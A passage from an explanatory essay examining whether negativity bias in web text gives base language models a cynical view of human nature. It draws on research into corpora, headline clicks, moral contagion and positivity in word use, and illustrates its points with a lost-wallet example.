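# Negativity bias in web text and whether base models absorb a cynical view of human nature

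## What a base model learns, and what it would mean for it to be cynical

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing, most of it from the web. People tend to notice, remember and pass on bad things more than equally strong good ones, which psychologists call negativity bias. As a result, crime, conflict and outrage may take up more of the web than of ordinary life, and a model trained on the web may learn to predict that people will behave worse than they do.

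Such an expectation could matter when people use the model. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) argues that text about how people use AI may lead a model to assume something about each new user's intentions before the user has typed anything. Whether ordinary web text has a similar effect depends on how a model learns and on what would count as too low an expectation.

### From corpus to base model

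The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice the units are tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In a simplified example with four candidates, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. A base model is a model trained only to predict the next token on a large corpus.

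Few developers publish their corpora, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) do so in *Olmo 3*, for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The main corpus contains 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic documents, about 7% from computer code and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. The developers started with 252.6 billion web documents. Removing spam, adult sites, non-English text and pages that were too short or too long left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. They then sorted these into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and chose how much of each to use partly by training small trial models and comparing their test scores. None of these steps is aimed at how the text portrays human conduct, but any of them can change it, so the tone of the web at large is only a rough guide to the tone of the corpus.

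A base model continues text, so it answers a question only if an answer is a likely continuation. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training. This usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model trains on requests and good responses to them. Preference tuning follows, in which the model trains on pairs of responses that people or other models have ranked. The result is a tuned model, the only kind most chatbot users have used.

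Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3, less than 1% of the size of the main corpus. But post-training changes the model's task, so a tuned model's remarks about people are poor evidence of the effect of the corpus alone. Researchers can sometimes separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their tuned versions. For three of the six, the developers have released a saved copy after each stage of post-training, so researchers can trace a change in behaviour to the stage where it appeared.

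The distinction between the two kinds of model has also become less clear. After the main corpus, Olmo 3's base model trained on another 100 billion tokens of selected material. Ettinger and colleagues explain that the developers included instructions and worked reasoning in this material to prepare the model for post-training. A recent base model may therefore get some of its manner from text that people wrote or generated for assistants.

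### What the training objective rewards

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to lower one quantity, the average negative log-probability of the token that in fact came next:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

The sum runs over T positions in the text, wₜ₊₁ is the actual next token at each position, and p is the probability the model gave that token, given all earlier tokens. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, 0.5 adds about 0.7, and 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the loss rises sharply when the model gives the actual token a very low probability.

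Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, sets out what a model with no limits on its capacity would do to make this loss as small as possible. It would reproduce the frequencies of the corpus:

p(next token | context) = count(context followed by that token) / count(context)

If the opening "A stranger found the wallet and..." occurred 1,000 times in a corpus and "returned" came next 400 times, a model would minimize its loss by giving "returned" a probability of 0.4. The number of real wallets that went back to their owners would not change this figure, and a theft in a novel would count as much as one in a court record.

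Actual models only approximate this. Izzo tested models of between 70 million and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on strings from their own training data, weighting the sample toward strings that recur. For 20% of the strings, the model's probabilities matched the corpus frequencies almost perfectly, and agreement generally improved with model size and more training. But the two differed widely for a long tail of strings, and the models did surprisingly badly on frequent strings that can continue in many ways. Most strings of twenty tokens or more also occur only once in a corpus. For a new sentence about a stranger and a wallet, there may be nothing to count, so the model has to generalize from related passages, and the formula does not determine which ones.

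Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper about tests of reasoning, that even carefully chosen training text would not ensure that good predictions are true. Good textbooks print wrong answers on purpose to explain the mistake, and Chan and colleagues found such passages in the corpus of an earlier Olmo model. A base model that continues a quiz question with a wrong answer and an explanation of the error may therefore be predicting very well.

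They go further and argue that a bias is a systematic error relative to the target a model was trained for, and that a base model was never trained for correctness. By the same reasoning, a base model that gives theft a higher probability than people's behavior warrants is not making a mistake at its own task if theft is what writers write about. It seems right that the model is not at fault, but researchers can still compare its probabilities with what people do, as long as they say that is what they are comparing. Anyone who uses the model to forecast conduct, or builds an assistant on top of it, has reason to care about the result.

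### Cynicism and generalized trust

In the psychology paper *The cynical genius illusion*, Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019) define cynicism as a negative appraisal of human nature. A cynic believes that self-interest is the ultimate motive for everything people do, including apparent kindness, and that people will go to any lengths to satisfy it. One of the paper's studies measured cynicism by asking people to rate, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed with eight statements, including "I think most people would lie to get ahead".

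This definition covers both motives and conduct, which other work weights differently. *Toward a social psychology of cynicism* (2023) mentions only motives, defining cynicism as the belief that people are primarily out for themselves. *Victims, Perpetrators, or Both?* (Stavrova, Ehlebracht and Vohs, 2020) includes treacherous behaviour in its definition.

The wallet sentence shows why both parts matter. A charitable completion might be "A stranger found the wallet and brought it round the same evening, because she knew how worried the owner would be." A cynical one might be "A stranger found the wallet and took the cash before dropping the rest in a bin." Another cynical completion is "A stranger found the wallet and returned it, having worked out that there would be a reward." Counting returned wallets would not detect the cynicism in this last example, because the conduct is good and only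 the motive is selfish.

Generalized trust is the expectation that most people, including strangers, will act honestly and fairly. Surveys usually ask whether most people can be trusted. DuLong's CNN article *Cynics not only lose out on friendships, love and opportunity* reports that the share of Americans who think so fell from nearly half in 1973 to about a third in 2018. Low trust and cynicism often go together, but someone may distrust strangers simply because she can't tell which of them are honest. *The intergroup dynamics of political cynicism* makes this distinction for politicians: distrusting them does not by itself make someone a cynic, but being convinced that they act solely from self-interest does. Conversely, someone who thinks everyone is selfish may still expect a stranger to return a lost wallet in a town where keeping it would ruin the finder's reputation.

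The psychological definition of cynicism does not require cynical beliefs to be false. In survey data from 41 countries, Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2016), in *Cynical beliefs about human nature and income*, found that cynical beliefs had a negative effect on income, and that the effect was weaker in societies with little prosocial behaviour and many homicides, where cynicism is nearer the truth.

A language model is cynical if it expects worse conduct or motives than some measurement of real people (the reference standard) supports. It helps to include this error in the definition because otherwise any model that gave some probability to theft would qualify. "Expects" can refer to the probabilities the model assigns to honest and dishonest continuations or to the forecasts it produces on request, and need not imply an inner conviction.

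Measuring even this modest expectation takes some care. The next token "kept" might lead to "kept the money" or to "kept it safe until the owner called", so a researcher has to sample many full continuations and sort them by what the stranger did. Users also often set a low "temperature", which makes likely tokens even more likely. In the illustration from Jurafsky and Martin, a low temperature raises the leading word's probability from 0.44 to 0.95. At such a setting, a model that leaned only slightly toward theft could produce continuations that almost all end in theft.

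### Rude, lenient and cynical models

Rudeness is one of two other faults that are easy to confuse with cynicism. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) studied toxic degeneration, in which base models produce toxic text even from harmless prompts. It scored the text with an automatic classifier for which toxicity means a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment. The score therefore measures a text's manner rather than its view of people. "A stranger found the wallet and, like the soft-hearted idiot he is, drove forty miles to give it back" is insulting but expects the best of the man, while "A stranger found the wallet and regrettably retained its contents" is polite but describes a dishonest act.

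The other is leniency, which concerns how a model judges what someone has done. A lenient model might add that nobody could blame the stranger for keeping the money. That moral judgment doesn't imply any estimate of how many strangers keep the money. Someone who judges theft harshly may believe that hardly anyone steals, and someone who readily excuses it may believe that everybody does.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a model can have low expectations of people without treating them softly. Kumar and colleagues trained copies of a tuned model on sets of invented documents, one of which portrayed the users of AI assistants as exploiters. The copies trained on this set were more inclined to assume that a user wanted validation, but their replies to 300 requests for advice scored lowest of all the models for validating the user, for indirectness and for accepting the user's framing.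 The evidence is indirect, because flattery is not quite the same as leniency toward wrongdoing, but it does count against treating a severe tone toward users as a sign of faith in them. The question about web text concerns only cynicism, the expectation that people will behave badly or from bad motives.

### Four claims, and four views

The suspicion that the web makes models cynical combines four claims, each of which could be true or false by itself.

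1. Much of the corpus is dark, in that a large share of it deals with crime, cruelty, conflict or deceit.
2. The corpus is darker than life.
3. The model's expectations follow the corpus.
4. Those expectations are worse than the truth.

A little notation shows how they connect. Let r be the share of real finders who return a wallet, which experimenters can measure by planting some. Let c be the share who return it in the corpus's accounts of such finds, and m the probability of a return according to the model. Then the corpus is darker than life, on this point, if c is less than r. The model follows the corpus if m stays close to c and moves when c moves. Its expectation is worse than the truth if m is less than r. The gap between model and life splits into two parts:

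m − r = (m − c) + (c − r)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of people who find a lost wallet return it, but only 50% of those in the corpus do. A model that estimated the chance at 50% would reproduce the corpus's full bias and be 20 points too low. A model that also drew on kinder passages about neighbours and lost dogs might estimate 75%, which is slightly too high even though the corpus figure is too low. A model could also underestimate honesty when the corpus is accurate. If 70% of finders in the corpus returned the wallet, a model that generalized from stories about burglary might still estimate 55%.

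The equation does not include the quantity of dark text. A corpus might have a tenth of its pages about crime and still accurately describe what people do with wallets they find, so a count of hateful or violent pages cannot by itself establish that a model is cynical. That requires measuring both people and the model.

There are four competing views. The most familiar is that models inherit the web's low opinion of people. In support of this, *Measurement of LLM's Philosophies of Human Nature* (Ni, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a "systemic lack of trust in humans" in current models' answers to a psychological questionnaire. A second view is that models are more likely to absorb too favorable a picture of people, because pleasant words outnumber unpleasant ones in written language. A third is that a base model has no single opinion of people that could be right or wrong, because it predicts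 many different writers and will finish the wallet sentence one way in a crime report and another way in a children's book. The fourth is that a dark picture of people is partly accurate, so a model that predicts the cash will be missing may sometimes be accurate rather than cynical.

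## The view that models inherit the web's low opinion of people

The argument for this view is that bad events hold people's attention more than good ones, which gives writers who want attention a reason to describe bad conduct. A small number of hostile writers also produce a disproportionate share of the text. A model that learns to predict this text will then give bad conduct a higher probability than it has in real life. Researchers have tested the claims about readers and writers, with mixed results. The claim about models rests mainly on the mathematics of prediction.

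### Negativity bias in people

In *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, Rozin and Royzman (2001) argue that negativity bias occurs in other animals as well as in people, and divide it into four parts.

Negative potency means that a bad event has more force than a good event of the same objective size, as when losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases. Steeper negative gradients mean that, as events get closer, bad ones come to seem worse faster than good ones come to seem better. Rozin and Royzman call the evidence for this minimal, and the clearest evidence comes from experiments on animal learning. Negativity dominance means that a mixture of good and bad seems worse than the sum of its parts. If a gambler finds losing $100 exactly as bad as winning $150 is good, the two should cancel out, but negativity dominance predicts that the gambler will feel worse off after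 both. Negative differentiation means that people draw finer distinctions among bad things than among good ones, and have a richer vocabulary for them.

Negativity dominance probably matters most for how people write about each other. Rozin and Royzman give the example of a single vice that brings down an otherwise good person, and ask how many lives a murderer would have to save to make up for one murder. An account of someone's life that includes one serious crime is likely to be mostly about the crime. Negative differentiation may add to this, since a writer with more words for betrayal than for loyalty can say more about betrayal.

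Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) argued in a parallel review that bad events affect people more than good ones. But people can react strongly to bad events and still think them rare. Someone may be appalled by a theft, for example, while believing that hardly anyone steals. Rozin and Royzman accept that good experiences are more common than bad ones, and that people use pleasant words more often. They cite Guido Peeters and his colleagues, who suggest that because bad events are rare, it makes sense to assume the best while watching for the worst. Negativity bias therefore helps explain what people stop to read, but it does not show that they have a low opinion of each other.

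### What readers click on

Some of the best evidence on reading comes from Upworthy, a website that built a huge audience in the 2010s by testing its headlines. Its editors wrote several headlines for a story, and the site showed them to visitors at random. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, obtained 22,743 of these trials from January 2013 to April 2015. They discarded trials with only one headline, which left 12,448 trials with about 53,700 headlines, 205 million showings and 2.8 million clicks. They then counted the positive and negative words in each headline using a standard word list.

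In a headline of average length, about fifteen words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%. All the headlines in a trial were for the same story, so the effect comes from how editors presented the story, not from what had happened. In one trial, 0.92% of those who saw a headline about someone whose boss tries to hush up a rape at work clicked on it. Another headline for the same story asked readers to give twelve minutes in support of the troops, and 0.21% of those who saw it clicked.

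People can prefer negative headlines without preferring stories about human wickedness. Words expressing sadness raised the click rate, but words expressing fear and moral words lowered it, and the result for words expressing anger was inconclusive. A headline that calls a story heartbreaking may be about an illness, not about how people treat each other. Upworthy's headlines also contained slightly more positive words than negative ones (2.83% of all words against 2.62%), even though the site chose headlines by testing what people clicked on. This may be partly because Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news, but the word counts still show that an incentive to be negative need not produce text that is negative overall.

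Other publishers may have responded more strongly. *How should we approach negative news in the media* (2025) cites research suggesting that news and headlines have become more negative over time. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) points out that journalists have another reason to write negative articles if users post links to them more often.

### What people share, and what they learn to write

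Moral language seems to help messages spread when people choose what to share publicly, although it put Upworthy's readers off. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted "moral-emotional" words, such as "hate", which appear in both a list of moral words and a list of emotional words. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 19% more retweets for gun control, 17% for same-sex marriage and 24% for climate change.

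Whether positive or negative moral-emotional words spread further varied by topic. On climate change, negative words were associated with more retweets, while positive words showed no clear association. On same-sex marriage, where most opinions expressed at the time were favourable, each positive word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative word with 13% fewer. *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* (2021) reports a more uniform pattern, in which negativity spread further after both good and bad political events.

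Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, questioned whether such correlations mean much. They applied the 2017 method to six other collections of tweets and, before adding any controls, found that moral-emotional words correlated with more sharing in only two. The number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet, a meaningless measure, correlated with more sharing in four of the six. They argued that very large social media datasets contain many accidental correlations, and that researchers can defend many different choices of controls.

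In reply, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, repeated the original study on 849,266 messages with a preregistered plan and found 15% more sharing per word. They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories and estimated an increase of 12% (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). The association therefore seems real, though smaller than first estimated. It is less certain that the words cause the sharing. News outlets show a similar pattern. In about 827,000 Facebook and Twitter posts from liberal and conservative outlets, *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) found 5% to 8% more shares for each negative word, except on the Facebook pages of conservative outlets, where negative words were associated with slightly fewer shares.

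Sharing probably affects a training corpus less than it affects someone reading a feed. A retweet puts the same words in front of more people, but the developers of Olmo 3 removed duplicate documents before training, so a widely copied text need not have more influence than an obscure one. Sharing would therefore have to change what people write to make the corpus more negative.

There is some evidence that social approval encourages outrage online. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues built a classifier to detect moral outrage, which they define as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When a user's outraged tweets received twice the usual number of likes and shares, their statistical model predicted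 2% to 3% more outrage from that user on the next day of tweeting. Two experiments with 240 participants, in a simulated version of Twitter, supported this finding. The effect is small, though it could accumulate over many days and users. It also seems fairly specific to outrage, since for negative tweets in general it was weaker among politically engaged users and absent among the less engaged.

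Outrage is different from cynicism. Someone who is furious that a senator lied presumably expected senators to tell the truth, or at least thought that they could. But the angry tweet still describes a person behaving badly, and often attributes a bad motive. A model trained on many such tweets could learn to predict misconduct as ordinary behavior, even though it surprised the people who wrote them.

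### Academic writing about human nature

The Olmo 3 corpus contains a good deal of academic writing, which makes general claims about people, whereas news and social media mostly describe particular acts. Lönnqvist (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Pessimism* that social psychology has its own incentives to portray people as cruel, obedient and biased, because journals and the press reward dramatic findings. He adds that findings about human failings last longer because they justify training, supervision and expert advice.

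Several of his examples are among the best-known experiments in the field. In the Stanford Prison Experiment, the researchers coached the guards to make the prisoners feel powerless, yet textbooks present the study as proof that ordinary students turn cruel when made prison guards. At Robbers Cave, a summer camp where two groups of boys became enemies, the researchers provoked the conflict by destroying property and blaming the rival group. The boys at an earlier camp, in 1953, resisted attempts to turn them against each other, but that result received little attention.

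Lönnqvist also compared the space that three introductory textbooks give to different topics. Conformity, stereotyping, prejudice, discrimination and aggression took up 77% to 80% of the pages he counted, and helping and cooperation took up the rest. That figure depends on his classification, since conformity is not obviously a vice, and the topics he counted as negative filled only 16% to 19% of each book. Still, this kind of writing may be a more plausible source of cynicism than crime news, because most readers know that a newspaper selects unusual events, whereas a textbook is supposed to describe how people normally behave.

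### How much a few hostile writers contribute

A corpus also gives more weight to people who write more. The training loss adds up over tokens, so someone who posts fifty messages affects it about fifty times as much as someone who posts one message of the same length. Suppose 3 of a forum's 100 users are hostile and write 50 posts each, while the other 97 write one friendly post each. The hostile 3% then write 150 of the 247 posts, or 61%.

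A minority of politically extreme users produce most of the political content that people see online, according to earlier research cited by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*. But extreme users need not be hostile, and algorithms select what people see partly for its power to provoke, so the full body of posts may be much milder. *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* (2026) notes that in some studies only a small proportion of all posts are hateful, even though citizens regard political conversation as far more hostile online than offline. Training data that included all the posts would then contain proportionally less hostility than a person's feed.

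The internet does not seem to create the hostile minority. In a cross-country survey, *Social media users experience more political hostility* (2026) found that the same people, those most driven by a desire for status, are hostile both online and face to face. But online writing leaves a record that a conversation does not, so these people have more influence over a corpus than over most conversations.

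Readers also overestimate the anger in what they read. Brady and colleagues messaged people within fifteen minutes of their tweeting about American politics and asked how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing the tweet. Other people then read the tweets and guessed how the writers had felt. Across three studies, readers rated the writers' outrage about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than the writers did. They did not overestimate happiness. Readers who spent more time following politics on social media overestimated outrage more, though the correlation was only about 0.2.

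These results concern how angry a writer seems, so they don't measure how far readers overestimate the number of hostile people. They do suggest one way text could mislead a model. Brady and colleagues propose that writers may exaggerate their outrage to win approval or show loyalty to a group. A model learns from the words and has no access to the milder feeling behind them. But the writers may also have played down their anger when a researcher asked about it, in which case the readers were closer to the truth.

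*Morality in the anthropocene* (2024), a review, reports that people feel more outrage at immoral acts they learn about online than at those they witness in person, and infers that the online acts are more extreme. If so, the web exaggerates the severity of misconduct as well as its frequency.

### From the text to the model

If writers describe selfish acts more often than decent ones, a model trained on their text could overestimate how common selfishness is. Suppose that 10% of acts are selfish and 90% are decent, and that writers produce five accounts of each selfish act and one of each decent act. Every 100 acts then yield 50 accounts of selfish acts and 90 of decent ones, so selfish acts make up 50 of 140 accounts, or about 36%. A model that matched the text would give a selfish act a probability of about 36%, more than three times the true rate.

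More generally, if a share p of acts is selfish and writers describe each of them k times as often as a decent act, the share of selfish acts in the text is

q = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If 10% of acts are selfish (p), doubling their coverage (k = 2) raises their share of the acts described in the corpus to 18%, and multiplying it by twenty raises their share to 69%. In the notation used earlier for lost wallets, the true rate of good conduct r is 90% and the rate in the corpus c is about 64%. If the model's estimate m equals c, the estimate is 26 points too low, and the whole error comes from the corpus.

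The studies of clicks and shares don't give a value for k. The Upworthy figure of 2.3% measures the effect of one word in the headline of a story the editors had already chosen, and the 12% figure concerns the spread of posts people had already written. But k depends on whether anyone writes about an act at all, which must vary enormously. A murder is almost certain to produce an article and an evening without one almost never does, so k for murder could be in the thousands. For small selfish acts, such as taking the last biscuit, k might be below 1, because people may be more likely to mention a favour. In that case the text would make people look better than they are.

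The example also assumes that the model reproduces the frequencies in its corpus. Izzo's tests confirmed this for only some strings, so m may differ from c.

### Television viewers and retold stories

People who take in a skewed selection of stories offer a rough parallel. In the 1970s the communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues argued that people who watch a lot of television, where violence is far more common than in life, come to see the world as more dangerous and other people as less trustworthy, a process they called cultivation. In American surveys, heavy viewers gave more fearful and mistrustful answers than light viewers.

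Around 1980 Paul Hirsch and Michael Hughes separately reanalysed American survey data and found that much of the difference disappeared when they controlled for several characteristics of the viewers at once. Someone living in a dangerous neighbourhood, for instance, may stay in and watch television because of the danger, and may be right to be afraid. Later reviews that pooled many studies still found a positive correlation of about 0.1 between viewing and such beliefs, but that corresponds to only roughly 1% of the variation between people.

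The effect on a model could be larger than this, because viewers can check what they see on television against their neighbours and colleagues, while a base model has only its corpus. But it could also be smaller, because the corpus is much broader than the violent programmes a heavy viewer watches. It includes recipes, obituaries, product reviews and local news about charity runs.

An early experiment, from 2023, seems to support the idea that models pick up the human preference for bad news. Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield gave ChatGPT stories from earlier experiments on people, asked it to retell them, and then had it retell its own versions. Negative and threatening details tended to remain, as they do when people pass stories on. But that version of ChatGPT is old, and its post-training could have contributed to the result. Keeping the threatening details of a story is also different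 from predicting that strangers will be a threat.

More recent evidence on a related question points the other way. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked nine tuned models how it would feel to win or lose various sums of money. When the models rated each outcome separately, eight of the nine rated gains more intensely than equal losses, the opposite of what we would expect if they had absorbed negative potency from human writing. The one base model tested, an older Llama model, did the same. On a scale from −50 to +50, its ratings averaged about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it. Marks and Vollberg describe the base-model result as preliminary, and the asymmetry largely disappeared when the models had to choose between gambles. The ratings also concern money rather than human conduct. Even so, the result makes it unsafe to assume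 that a bias in the people who write the text will reappear in the model.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption behind the 36% figure that a model cannot distinguish how often a genre describes something from how often it happens. A reader who knew that a selfish act is five times as likely to be written about as an unselfish one could correct for the difference. The odds of a selfish act in the text are 50 to 90, and dividing the first number by five gives 10 to 90, which is the true rate of 10%. The corpus contains material for such a correction, including crime statistics and complaints that the news reports only bad things. A model can also lower its loss by learning that crime reports are about crimes and most diary entries are not, so it need not predict selfishness 36% of the time in both. But the training objective does not reward working out the true rate, because a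 model that continued crime reports as if most people in them were honest would predict those reports badly. A sentence such as "A stranger found the wallet and..." could come from either kind of text, and the arithmetic does not determine which rate the model will use to finish it.

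## The view that written language makes models too charitable

The opposite view also starts from a finding about text, which is that people use pleasant words more often than unpleasant ones. A model that learns to predict their writing may therefore learn to describe people too kindly. The finding has held up fairly well, but it takes several more steps to get from word frequency to a model's expectations about how people behave, and researchers have tested few of those steps.

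### The Pollyanna hypothesis

In 1969 the psychologists Jerry Boucher and Charles Osgood proposed that people everywhere use positive words more often than negative ones. They named the idea after Pollyanna, the orphan in a 1913 novel who finds something to be glad about in every situation. Science Connected Magazine's *Preference for Positive, Happy Words* (2022) quotes their summary that "Humans tend to look on (and talk about) the bright side of life". Their evidence came from small studies in several cultures, and included the finding that negative prefixes attach more often to positive words, as in "unhappy", than to negative ones, as in "non-violent".

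In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014) tested the hypothesis on a much larger scale. They assembled 24 corpora in ten languages from books, newspapers, Twitter, song lyrics, subtitles and web pages. From each corpus they took at least 5,000 of the most frequent words, regardless of meaning. They paid native speakers to rate how each word made them feel, from 1 (saddest) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (happiest), and collected 50 ratings per word, or about five million in total. In every corpus the median word scored above 5. Spanish web pages had the highest median and Chinese books the lowest.

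The English ratings came from an earlier study by the same group. Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2011) reported in *Positivity of the English language* that, of the 5,000 most common words in each source, 78.8% scored above neutral in books, 78.4% in the *New York Times*, 72.0% on Twitter and 64.1% in song lyrics. The *New York Times* figure was high even though one would expect a newspaper to show negativity bias.

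These percentages count each word once, however often it occurs, whereas a model's training loss counts every occurrence. Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2011) took frequency into account in *Positive words carry less information than negative words*. They used existing English, German and Spanish word lists, whose compilers had chosen words to cover the whole range from unpleasant to pleasant. On a scale from −1 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant), the words on the English list averaged 0.05. When weighted by their frequency in about a trillion tokens of web text, they averaged 0.31. The German and Spanish averages also rose with weighting.

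The two results seem compatible. If people use pleasant words more often, a list of the most frequent words will contain more of them than a list that covers the range evenly.

### The dispute over ratings and frequency

In *The language-dependent relationship between word happiness and frequency* (2015), Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer nevertheless challenged the other group's claim that the positivity bias hardly depends on how common a word is. They also suspected that the survey had pushed the ratings up. They argued that function words, such as "the" and "not", should be neutral, but the scores for these words varied widely and leaned positive. The survey had also used cartoon faces to mark the scale, and people tend to see an unsmiling face as slightly negative.

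In *Reply to Garcia et al.*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2015) answered that many function words do carry feeling. The list that Garcia and colleagues used includes "greatest", which scored 7.26, and "worst", which scored 2.10. The plainest function words scored as neutral, with 4.98 for "the" and 4.94 for "of", so the faces on the rating scale had not raised every score. For words that also appeared in a separate survey with a different format, the two medians differed by only 0.07 points. Common words in English books averaged about 5.5, so an error of that size would not remove the positive bias.

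The argument about frequency was largely about statistical method. By the method Garcia and colleagues preferred, a word used ten times as often in English books scores about 0.09 points higher. Dodds and colleagues objected that this analysis used an incomplete word list, which also included Twitter words such as "lolz" that were out of place in a study of books. They instead compared scores with each word's frequency rank, and found that scores fell by about 0.15 points between the most common word and the 5,000th. By either method, common words are slightly more pleasant than rare ones, so weighting words by how often they occur should not reverse the bias.

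A more basic doubt is that the raters saw each word by itself. An anonymous reviewer of a later paper suggested that people may give an isolated word its nicest meaning, which would mean the bias came from the survey and not the language. In a post on Languages of the World, *More on "language as a vehicle for happiness"* (2015), a linguist objected that words are only a small part of language. The linguist also complained that the ten languages studied are about 0.2% of the world's total and that six of them belong to one family. The choice of languages matters little for a model such as Olmo 3, whose developers removed non-English text, but the objection about words matters a great deal.

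### Cheerful words and cynical claims

Like toxicity scores, word ratings measure how a text sounds, not what it claims about people, so a newspaper full of crime can have a pleasant vocabulary. "Murder", "terrorist" and "rape" are all among the most common words in the *New York Times*, but raters gave high scores to "couple" (7.30), "million" (7.38) and "first" (6.82), and all three of those words could appear in a report of a theft.

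A writer can even expect the worst of someone while using cheerful words throughout, as in "A cheerful stranger found the wallet, thanked his lucky stars and treated his friends to a wonderful dinner." A count of positive and negative words would rate this sentence as very happy, although the man is a thief. It would give a much lower rating to "A stranger found the wallet beside the body and struggled through a terrible storm to return it to the dead man's widow", which describes an honest man.

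Reviews show how common such mismatches are. In *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, Aithal and Tan (2021) studied reviews of restaurants, films, hotels, consumer products and scientific papers. Even the negative reviews contained more positive than negative words. This is partly because reviewers write "not great" instead of "bad", but only 11.3% of the positive words came directly after a "not". Aithal and Tan therefore trained a classifier to judge whole sentences. In negative reviews, it labelled 65.2% of the sentences with positive words as negative, compared with 73.1% of all sentences. Because they trained it on full reviews, its labels for single sentences are less certain, but the positive words did little to make these sentences favourable.

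Pleasant words can also be a poor guide to how the people who use them feel. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* compared tweets from American counties with survey data on happiness. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of all the positive emotion words in the tweets, yet people used them more in counties with lower well-being. The correlation between a standard count of positive words and happiness was slightly negative (−0.13), but became slightly positive (0.13) once the researchers removed the most frequent words.

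A model does learn which words are common, so the positive tilt could still affect what it writes. Garcia and colleagues measured the tilt using self-information, −log P(w), which is like the training loss for a word w predicted without context. In English, the correlation between a word's pleasantness and its self-information was −0.37, so pleasant words are generally easier to predict. When the researchers used four-word sequences to account for context, the correlation weakened to −0.25, though they note that these estimates are less accurate.

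They give the example of "violent", which is easier to predict after "dangerous murderers are" than after "fluffy bunnies are". A base model can use thousands of words of context, so the general advantage of pleasant words may hardly affect how it continues a crime report. It might matter more for an ambiguous opening such as "A stranger found the wallet and...", but a pleasant next word wouldn't necessarily lead to the stranger acting honestly.

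### Self-presentation, advice and fiction

The view that written language makes models too charitable therefore needs evidence that text describes people as better than they are. Whether it does depends partly on why people favour pleasant words. Warriner and Kuperman note in *Keeping it cool* that researchers usually attribute this preference either to most experiences in life being good or to the social benefits of positive talk. Cheerful text may be accurate if the first explanation is right, but it may flatter people if they are cheerful in order to get on with each other.

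There is some evidence for each explanation. *A Positivity Bias in Written and Spoken English* found a larger positivity bias in the everyday speech of extraverted and agreeable people, which fits the social explanation. Smithsonian Magazine's *Researchers Find Word Optimism Is Linked to National Misery* describes research linking changes in the positivity of language over time to changes in national happiness, which suggests that circumstances also matter. Both explanations could be true, but neither study compared what people wrote about their conduct with what they did.

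Self-presentation is probably the most direct way that text makes people look better than they are. Someone who returns a lost wallet may post about it, while someone who keeps one has good reason not to. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of finders return the wallet and are three times as likely to write about it as those who keep it. By the same arithmetic as for the coverage of selfish acts, 87.5% of the accounts would describe a return, so c would be 17.5 points higher than r. Job applications, company websites and dating profiles presumably have a similar slant.

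However, the owners of lost wallets also write, and they are more likely to complain about a theft than to record that nothing happened. People may also praise their own honesty while disparaging other people's, as in "I handed it in, which is more than most people would do". No one seems to have measured how these effects balance out across a training corpus, so the argument from self-presentation is plausible but unproven.

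Advice and instruction are a different case, because they describe how people should act. A corpus contains many statements that one should hand in lost property, and a model might carry some of this into its predictions of what people do. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) offers some indirect evidence. Researchers asked a model for the average value, the ideal value and a sample value of various quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. In 24 of 36 cases the sample fell on the ideal side of the model's average, where chance would give about 18 (p = 0.033).

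If the same pull affected predictions about conduct, a model might estimate fairly accurately how many people keep lost wallets and still write about too many people who return them. But most of the quantities do not involve honesty, and the result does not show whether the pull comes from advice in the corpus or from post-training. Advice can also imply that people behave badly, as when a notice in an office kitchen asks people not to steal the milk.

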